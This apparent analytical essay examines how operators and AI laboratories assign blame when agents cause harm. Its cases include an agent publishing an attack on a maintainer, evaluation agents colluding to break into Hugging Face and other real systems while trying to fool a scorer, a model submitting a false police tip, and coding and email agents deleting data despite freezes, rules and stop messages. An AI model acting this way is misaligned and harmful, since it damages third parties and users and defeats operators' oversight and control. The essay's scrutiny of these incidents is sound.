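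The writing style suggests that a model wrote the attack but, like the earlier evidence, doesn't show that nobody asked for it. The agent's posts are full of habits typical of AI writing and use straight apostrophes. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, as though someone had pasted it from a word processor.

The evidence that separates the first explanation from the second is thinner, consisting mainly of the operator's denial, the agent's muddled comment about later guidance, and the lack of an obvious motive. A troll would probably have attacked more people and skipped the apology, and nobody could have counted on the post going viral. Somebody did launch a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no link to the operator were more likely behind it. One of Shambaugh's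 readers, who signed as Évelyne, thought the attack was too unlike the agent's other writing and suspected that a human was role-playing through the agent.

On this evidence, Shambaugh's original estimate of 75% looks a little high, but "more probable than not", as he told Weiss in March, seems right. Even his original estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that the operator's central claim is false.

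### Whether the degree of autonomy matters

Shambaugh thinks people make too much of whether a person directed the attack. A post does the same damage to someone's reputation whoever thought of it. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places where people had linked directly to its post. If a person directed the attack, anyone can now easily harass large numbers of strangers with little risk of being traced. The alternative is hardly better, because it means fairly innocent instructions can produce the same result.

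A commenter called ag disagreed under the second post in which Shambaugh made this argument. Ag thought it "very important" who was behind the attack, because blurring the line lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error they are working to fix.

Ag has the stronger argument about blame. A victim mostly needs the post corrected and the agent stopped, and the cause matters little for that. But someone judging the operator has to know whether they were malicious or careless, and someone trying to prevent a repeat has to know whether a person or a persona file caused the problem. Shambaugh seems to have wanted to know too, since his first post asked the operator to reveal which model the agent used and what its SOUL.md contained.

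### From "I did not instruct it" to "I am not responsible"

Even if the denial is true in every detail, it does not clear the operator, because people can be responsible for things they didn't order. A driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake is responsible if the car rolls away. The operator did not quite claim to be cleared either. They wrote that many people would call them irresponsible, and that they didn't really know whether they were.

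This kind of fault is usually called negligence, which means failing to take the care that a sensible person would take to avoid harming others. The harm must have been foreseeable, because nobody can guard against something they had no reason to expect, but it need not have been intended. So "I did not instruct it" is a good answer to a charge of malice, but not to one of negligence.

The operator has a reasonable case that the agent's behavior was hard to foresee. The configuration was mild, and its one firm rule forbade more or less what the agent did. Few people who read that SOUL.md beforehand would have predicted an essay on a stranger's insecurities. OpenClaw had come out only about two weeks earlier, and Shambaugh knew of no previous case in which an agent outside a laboratory had tried to get its way by attacking someone's reputation. The worst outcome the operator had anticipated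 was that maintainers would lose some time, close the pull request and block the account.

But a harm is foreseeable if something of its kind was a real possibility, even if nobody could have predicted the exact event. Maintainers turn down pull requests all the time, so the agent was almost certain to meet a rejection. It had instructions to push back against people, call things out and blog about its work on GitHub, so it might well write something unpleasant about whoever rejected it. The operator had also kept their own accounts and data out of its reach, which suggests they thought it could misbehave. They took no similar precaution for the people it would contact, although they could easily have had the agent save its posts as drafts and reviewed each one before it went online.

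The operator's position is weakest for the six days after the attack. Even if they could not have foreseen it, they knew something had gone wrong once the agent reported the reaction. They could have read the post, removed it and switched the agent off, but instead they sent a five-word message. However, the agent attacked nobody else during that time, and the additional harm was mostly that the post stayed online and other projects kept receiving unsolicited code.

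MJ Rathbun defended its operator in the same GitHub comment about later guidance. The agent argued that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand". This is backwards, because a warning given in advance is evidence of care, while a reprimand afterwards shows only that the boss has noticed. The agent also asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. An operator can shut the agent down, as this one did within days.

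Others share responsibility for the attack. OpenClaw's makers supply a persona file that agents may rewrite, and some company trained a model that wrote the attack without refusing. Shambaugh told Weiss that safeguards probably have to exist at every level, from the laboratories to the people who run the agents. But the operator is still partly responsible, since only the operator chose to run this agent with these instructions and not to watch it.

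Some people would disregard foreseeability. On Hacker News, in a thread below a comment by japhyr, one user proposed that operators should face the same legal liability for an agent's threats or defamation as if they had typed the words. Another agreed, because under any weaker rule people could blame their own abuse on an agent. The operator has the agent's account keys, so nobody can prove whether the operator or the agent wrote a message.

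Such a rule would have made the deleted machine much less important. It would also treat a careless operator like a malicious one, which seems harsh when the carelessness was slight. And it might not have helped Shambaugh. By March he no longer considered the post libellous, since the untrue parts were not seriously defamatory. Even if it had been libellous, he told Weiss, finding the operator would have meant subpoenaing GitHub for an email address, and then the email provider.

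## How AI laboratories describe their own agents' break-ins

MJ Rathbun's operator could have blamed the company that trained the agent's model. A laboratory that tests its own model can't do this, because it made the agent that "decided" what to do. It can still choose which of its failures to emphasise, either that its staff didn't contain the model or that the model behaved badly.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's first account was mostly about its models, but the company later admitted more mistakes by its staff. Anthropic first blamed the set-up of the tests and later put more of the blame on its models.

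### Who does what in OpenAI's sentences

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face published the first public description, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents were involved. It wrote that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion from end to end, and that the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. It evidently assumed that somebody was behind the agents, because it called them "the attacker's agents".

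On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The post disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but its title did not mention this. OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The table lists the grammatical subject of some key sentences from both accounts, and any human choice that OpenAI named in them.

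| Month | What OpenAI wrote | Subject | Human choice named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The incident "was driven by a combination of OpenAI models" | The incident | Making the models refuse fewer hacking requests, "for evaluation purposes" |
| July | "The models identified and chained vulnerabilities" | The models | None |
| July | "the models were hyperfocused on finding a solution" | The models | None |
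| July | "We estimate maximal cyber capabilities" by testing without the usual filters | We | The design of the test |
| July | Safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" | The safeguards | Leaving them off, though OpenAI did not say who decided this |
| August | "OpenAI models circumvented controls designed to isolate them" | OpenAI models | None |
| August | "we would grant access to Artifactory", a store of software packages | We | Network access |
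| August | "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident" | The monitors | Leaving them off, again without a named decision-maker |
| August | The wider implications of earlier warning signs "were not yet understood" | The implications | None |

OpenAI makes the models the grammatical subject whenever it describes harm. It uses "we" when it explains how and why it runs tests, and it does not say who made several of the decisions that left the models unguarded.

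The sentences are still true, since the models carried out the attack and OpenAI acknowledged the reduced safeguards on the first day. But in July it gave a reason with each admission, such as the need to measure a model's full capabilities, so reducing the safeguards looked like part of the method rather than a mistake.

Fortune (2026) reported within days that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

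In August OpenAI admitted mistakes. It already had software that monitored the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also noticed agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

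OpenAI issued its security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. In its first post, OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated" and had not mentioned the signs in May, perhaps because its writers hadn't yet heard of them.

OpenAI also comes closest to saying "the agent decided" in its August account, which calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That description is accurate about the choice of target, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had instructed them to hack and made them less likely to refuse, and it then lost track of what they were hacking.

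### What METR found, and what it could not examine

OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

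METR's finding on motive differs from OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve as specified, and within hours they had found a way to work out the flags anyway. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they wanted to get round this check. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

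Describing a model as "hyperfocused" on an answer seems to blame a defect in the model, whereas describing hundreds of agents trying to fool a scorer on impossible tasks also suggests that the test was badly designed. OpenAI's August figures support the suggestion about the test. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also conceded that the agents had no safe way to give up.

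METR found that some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, so it did not attribute their behaviour to confusion alone.

Limits on METR's access reduced how much of OpenAI's account it could confirm. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. METR could therefore examine what the agents did, but not whether staff should have acted on the signs in late May. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff acted.

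OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators had so many transcripts that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had altered a few of the transcripts. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

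METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this had influenced some judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

This is far more outside scrutiny than Amazon's account of Kiro or the statement by MJ Rathbun's operator received. According to The Decoder, METR has called for still more scrutiny, through independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

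### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The press soon settled on the word "rogue" for the agents. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, but quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "a significant security incident". OpenAI's post of 21 July doesn't contain the word "rogue". TechSpot later wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue" as well.

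Critics such as Hannes Cools object that "rogue" language hides human decisions. The word implies that the operator had proper control for the agent to escape. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that long-established security basics still determine how such cases turn out. McKerchar was writing for Sophos, which sells security products, so this conclusion suits its business, but OpenAI's admissions about its monitors mostly support it.

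Others think the agents' conduct is a real finding, and that blaming only the staff would hide it. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. Nobody had told the agents to pool their work or to attack a third party. OpenAI quoted agents that found the message board and declined to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". A faulty set-up alone doesn't easily explain why some agents refused and others joined in.

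This side also has a practical argument. If the only lesson is to seal the test environment properly, nobody has to ask what the same model would do for a customer who gives it internet access on purpose.

OpenAI's follow-up test offers some support both for blaming the set-up and for blaming the models. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT, but that set-up was suppressing a tendency the models already had. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. So even when a developer attributes an incident to its model, the behaviour traces back to something its staff did.

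"Rogue" is a bad word for this incident because it implies both that nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face and that nobody could have prevented it. The first claim is true on all the evidence so far, but OpenAI's own estimate about its monitors contradicts the second.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. As in the MJ Rathbun case, this addresses malice but leaves open the question of negligence. A legal advocacy group has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California has also sued.

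### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, and reported them on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

A partner company, Irregular, had built the tests. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic attributed this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and to a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were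 part of the exercise.

Like Amazon, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up and largely cleared its product. It also listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, all of which made Anthropic look better.

Anthropic did name human failures, however. Nobody had properly checked the internet connections before testing began or watched the logs in real time, and the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making the repairs but leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's.

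Anthropic changed its explanation after about a month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admitted that its spring security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

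On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation outright. It admitted that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, because its only evidence had been Claude's own statements.

The new assessment rested partly on experiments. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly stated in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the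 incident, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks at least partly like a rationalisation.

In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its most recent model had stopped when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran that moment, the model continued the attack in most cases, and the company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

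Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. But the set-up was the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. This difference is the best evidence in any of these accounts that the staff were not solely to blame.

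Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Some of the press reported only this operational failure. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, its article about the September assessment, that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and that the model had simply believed what it was told. That is close to the explanation Anthropic had just withdrawn, and it understates the model's responsibility, which headlines using the word "rogue" overstated.

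A separate case is harder to attribute to a misconfiguration, because the operator, the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave the model internet access. The institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic developed, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped providing internet access as standard.

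In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As written, these terms are broader than what OpenAI allowed, and the investigation could cover some of the human decisions.

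### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, covers less serious cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have, such as working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company sorted the cases into four categories, each worded with "Claude" as the grammatical subject. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can check very little of the account.

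The exception is a case that the Philadelphia police discussed publicly. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about unsolved murders on the department's website. The model falsely wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that the message went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

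Anthropic explained that Claude had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thus admits a gap in the rules, which is a fair but partial explanation. The model's judgement was also at fault, because a person in the same position would not need a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case.

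The bigger human decision was to let a model make up tasks and carry them out on random live pages. Anyone who does this often enough will eventually hit a page where a false entry matters, even if they can't guess which one. Anthropic seems to have conceded this by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

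The police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to notice the tip and tell the city. They did not argue about whose fault the tip was. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, for a total delay of 81 days. Most of that time went to noticing the tip, not to deciding whether to disclose it.

The complaint also shows a weakness in the claim of minimal impact. The harm was small because the message went to spam, which Anthropic did not control. If an officer had followed up on the tip, Anthropic would not have known to warn anyone for more than two months.

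### The accounts side by side

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 under the headline "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The model is the subject of both headlines and of most of the laboratories' own sentences about harm.

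OpenAI and Anthropic published enough to compare in detail. Where an account changed, the table gives both versions.

| Account | Cause named | Human decision admitted | Outside check | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in | At first, models fixated on a test. Later, misaligned models and missing safeguards. | At first, reduced safeguards. Later, also monitors left off and warning signs missed. | METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour, and the security firm CrowdStrike on the intrusion | About 10 days for the break-in, and more than two months for the signs in late May |
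| Anthropic on break-ins during its partner's tests | At first, mainly an operational failure. Later, also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. | Internet access left unchecked, no limits in the prompts, too little monitoring | METR, under an agreement signed by September | Three to four months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and more than seven for the fourth |
| Anthropic on the false police tip | Claude submitting a form that it should not have | Instructions that did not rule out form submissions | Philadelphia police confirmed the tip and its date | About 12 weeks |

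## "I told it to stop": ignored instructions and the agent's admission

Anthropic's instructions to Claude before the false police tip did not forbid submitting forms. In three other incidents, the operators said the agent had broken a rule it was given. Jason Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, Summer Yue had told her agent to wait for approval, and Jer Crane's company had written rules against guessing. When asked afterwards, each agent admitted in writing that it had done wrong.

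### Lemkin's code freeze

In July 2025 Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was using Replit's coding agent to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He wrote the instructions and Replit hosted the agent, so they shared the operator's role.

Huang recounts that Lemkin put his most important limits in capital letters. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". None of these instructions restricted the agent's access. It was working in a development area, where people try things out, but it could also run commands on the production database, which holds the live data.

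On the ninth day the agent deleted the 1,206 executive records. Huang says it also fabricated 4,000 user records. Lemkin blamed the product. He posted that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze", and NDTV quotes him asking how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible" and offered a refund. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system (which returns a project to an earlier state) and started work on a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

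Unlike Amazon in the dispute over Kiro, Masad did not blame the user. This may be because Lemkin was a customer complaining in public, while Amazon's user was its own employee. Lemkin objected that the agent had disobeyed him, but Masad's reply was about whether a disobedient agent should be able to touch live data at all.

### Yue's inbox, minute by minute

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini to sort her email. After it had worked well for weeks on a "toy" test inbox, she pointed it at her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

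The agent could run commands on the computer, including ones that put mail in the trash, and it started running them without waiting for Yue, who was watching from her phone. Her screenshots show four messages in about three minutes. The last column of the table gives each message's status after an OpenClaw update that came out within days.

| Time | Yue's message | Stop command after the update? |
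|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No, it is a question |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | Yes, if the message contains nothing else |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | Not among the phrases listed |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | Yes |

The agent carried on throughout. It had labelled one command "Nuclear option" and another "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The first was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", and she ended the processes there by hand.

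Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshots targeted older mail and excluded anything on the keep list.

Yue blamed herself. When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake, she replied, "Rookie mistake, to be honest," as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She added that she "got overconfident" after the weeks of success on the test inbox.

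An operator can say "I told it to stop" without disowning what the agent did. Yue said that she gave orders and the agent did not comply, but she didn't use this to deny responsibility. That was probably easier because the lost email was her own and nobody was asking her for compensation. The press was more willing than she was to blame the agent. The Daily Star used "rogue" in its headline, and Slashdot's headline was *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

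OpenClaw is open-source software, so Yue, unlike Lemkin, had no vendor to complain to. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had already warned people that it was unfinished. The closest thing to a reply was in the release notes for an update that lengthened the list of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but the added phrases include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and one of the examples is "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", so the connection is fairly obvious.

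### Why it started and why it didn't stop

The agent acted in Yue's inbox without approval, then kept going after she objected. These two failures need separate explanations.

Yue attributes the first failure to context compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The emails an agent reads use up that space along with the user's messages, so a big inbox fills it quickly. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* explains that, near the limit, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages as they were. Yue's instruction was by then among the older messages. If the summary left out "don't action until I tell you to", the model still had the task of cleaning up the inbox but no longer had the instruction to wait.

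Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue gave the instruction while the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts. This makes the explanation more plausible, because a summary that kept the archiving task but lost the exception for this inbox would produce roughly what she saw.

Compaction and its loss of detail are documented, but the claim that it dropped this rule that evening is an inference. Yue stated it as fact ("it lost my original instruction"), whereas according to Slashdot's summary of the TechCrunch report, she "believes" the volume of data triggered compaction. She could have checked, because OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk and saves the compaction summary in the session's transcript. The published screenshots don't settle the question, because they are also consistent with the model breaking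 a rule that was still in its context.

OpenClaw's documentation also describes a safeguard that reminds the agent, before each compaction, to save important notes to its memory files. If Yue's version had that feature, the agent either ignored the reminder or did not count her rule as important.

Compaction can't explain the second failure, because her stop messages were new and compaction leaves recent messages alone. The more likely explanation is how OpenClaw handles messages that arrive while the agent is busy.

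First, OpenClaw may not have recognised Yue's messages as commands. Commenters told her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded, so the software halts the agent without going through the model. But this works only if the whole message matches an entry on a fixed list. The update added two of her phrases to that list, so her version presumably lacked them and treated her orders as ordinary chat.

In some of OpenClaw's settings, ordinary chat messages wait until the agent has finished what it is doing, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. A copy of the documentation in openskynet, an offshoot of the project, lists one of these settings, "collect", as the default. OpenClaw's default has since become "steer", which tries to deliver a message while the agent is still working. Only the "interrupt" setting aborts tools that are already running.

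If Yue was using the default "collect" setting, her four messages did not reach the model until it was too late, and it would be wrong to say that the agent ignored her. This is an inference from documentation and release notes, and nobody has shown which setting she used. The screenshots show only that she sent the messages and the deletions continued.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which the cloud provider Railway hosted. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

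The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the production data and the volume's own backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

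The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Nobody could have told this agent to stop in time, so Crane pointed instead to the standing rules it had been given. He wrote that PocketOS had configured the agent "with explicit safety rules", in addition to Cursor's own. He also stressed that the company was paying for the most expensive model, because he expected vendors to reply that he should have used a better one.

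Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He doesn't list PocketOS, although it had left the token where an agent could find it. He says he created the token to manage web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. That is a fair defence on the token but a weaker one on the backups, since he quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

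Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded much as Masad had, writing that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later he put it differently to ABC News. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token, which had "decided to call a legacy endpoint", an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. By calling it a "customer" AI, Cooper attributed the agent to PocketOS, though he also conceded a gap in Railway's own system.

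Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups about 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane spoke. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report contains no reply from either.

Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave a longer answer in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system executed it as it would have executed a request from any script. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but those who used the API had no such delay. Railway now applies the same delay to both. Tom's Hardware read the post as an admission of some fault.

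Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed narrower types that already existed, including one restricted to a single project and environment, and said PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. But he admitted that Railway's set-up process hadn't made the choice obvious.

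The Daily WTF, a site about programming mishaps, explained that even the narrowest token can do anything within its environment, so one made to change web settings in production could still delete production volumes. Crane was therefore wrong that no limits existed, but right that he could not have obtained a token restricted to the job he wanted. The Daily WTF also concluded, less favorably to Crane, that anyone holding such a powerful token has to guard it carefully.

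### An instruction and a permission

Lemkin, Yue and Crane had all set their limits through written instructions to the model. Such an instruction works only if it is in the context window and the model understands that it applies to the case at hand and gives it more weight than finishing the task.

Yue's rule probably failed because it was no longer in the model's context window. PocketOS's rule may have failed because its wording didn't cover what the agent did. The rule, which the agent later quoted, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program for tracking changes to code), but the agent sent a web request to a cloud provider. That request was at least as destructive as a git command, and a sensible person would have seen that the rule's purpose applied. Perhaps the model should have too. Lemkin's freeze was clear enough, so his agent either lost the instruction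 or had it and acted against it.

Permissions work differently from instructions because they are checked outside the model. When an agent sends a delete request, the server checks what the agent's token allows and refuses if deletion isn't included, regardless of what the model has read, forgotten or concluded. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given.

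Crane reached much the same view. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote, and he asked that deletions require a confirmation an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a human. This is good advice, but it weakens part of his complaint, because if everyone should know that written rules don't bind an agent, PocketOS's own written rules were not much of a precaution.

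Most of the fixes that followed were technically enforced. Replit's separation of databases keeps an agent working in development away from live data, even if it fails to follow its instructions. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the new delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent", and the delay works equally well against both and against human error.

A user can choose an enforced limit and still not get it, because the software that enforces it can have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

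Some limits are also hard to express as permissions. No server can check whether Yue would want to keep an email. If an agent is eventually going to delete mail, it needs permission to do so, and she would then be relying on its judgement. But so far she had only asked for suggestions, and an agent with read-only access could have made those just as well.

An ignored instruction excuses the operator more when the vendor offered no way to restrict the agent except written instructions. Replit announced its planning-only mode after the deletion, which suggests that Lemkin had no such mode available. If so, much of the fault is Replit's. An operator who could have restricted the agent's access but only gave it a written instruction has a much weaker excuse.

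### What a stop order proves

A timestamped stop message shows that the operator wanted the agent to stop at that moment. It counts against the suspicion that the operator secretly approved, a suspicion that MJ Rathbun's operator never dispelled.

The time of an order to stop matters as much as the operator's wish to stop the agent. Yue's message at 6:00 was a question, and she first ordered the agent to stop at 6:01. Anything the agent trashed before then breached her original instruction, if the agent still had it, but did not defy an order to stop. When an agent works in seconds, an operator can easily describe damage done before the order as defiance of it.

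The message doesn't show whether the operator had a working way to stop the agent. Yue did have one, but she had to run to reach it. If the commenters were right, she could also have stopped the agent from the device in her hand by typing only "stop". It is hard to blame anyone for not guessing that "Stop don't do anything" is a worse command than "stop". Still, she had weeks to try interrupting the agent on the toy inbox, and a single attempt might have exposed the problem while only test emails were at risk.

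Lemkin's freeze seems to have been a request that nothing enforced. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a stop button to help. The only controls that could have worked were ones in place before the agent started, such as a token with fewer permissions or a delay.

An operator who says "I told it to stop" is therefore reporting an attempt to stop the agent. Whether the attempt was reasonable depends on what the operator knew about the agent's controls, which most operators' accounts leave out.

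### The agent's admission

Crane's post relies heavily on what the agent wrote when he asked it to explain the deletion. The title calls this a confession. "This is not me speculating about agent failure modes," he wrote, and he called the statement "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent opened its confession by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued, "and that's exactly what I did". It wrote that it had assumed, without checking, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle I was given".

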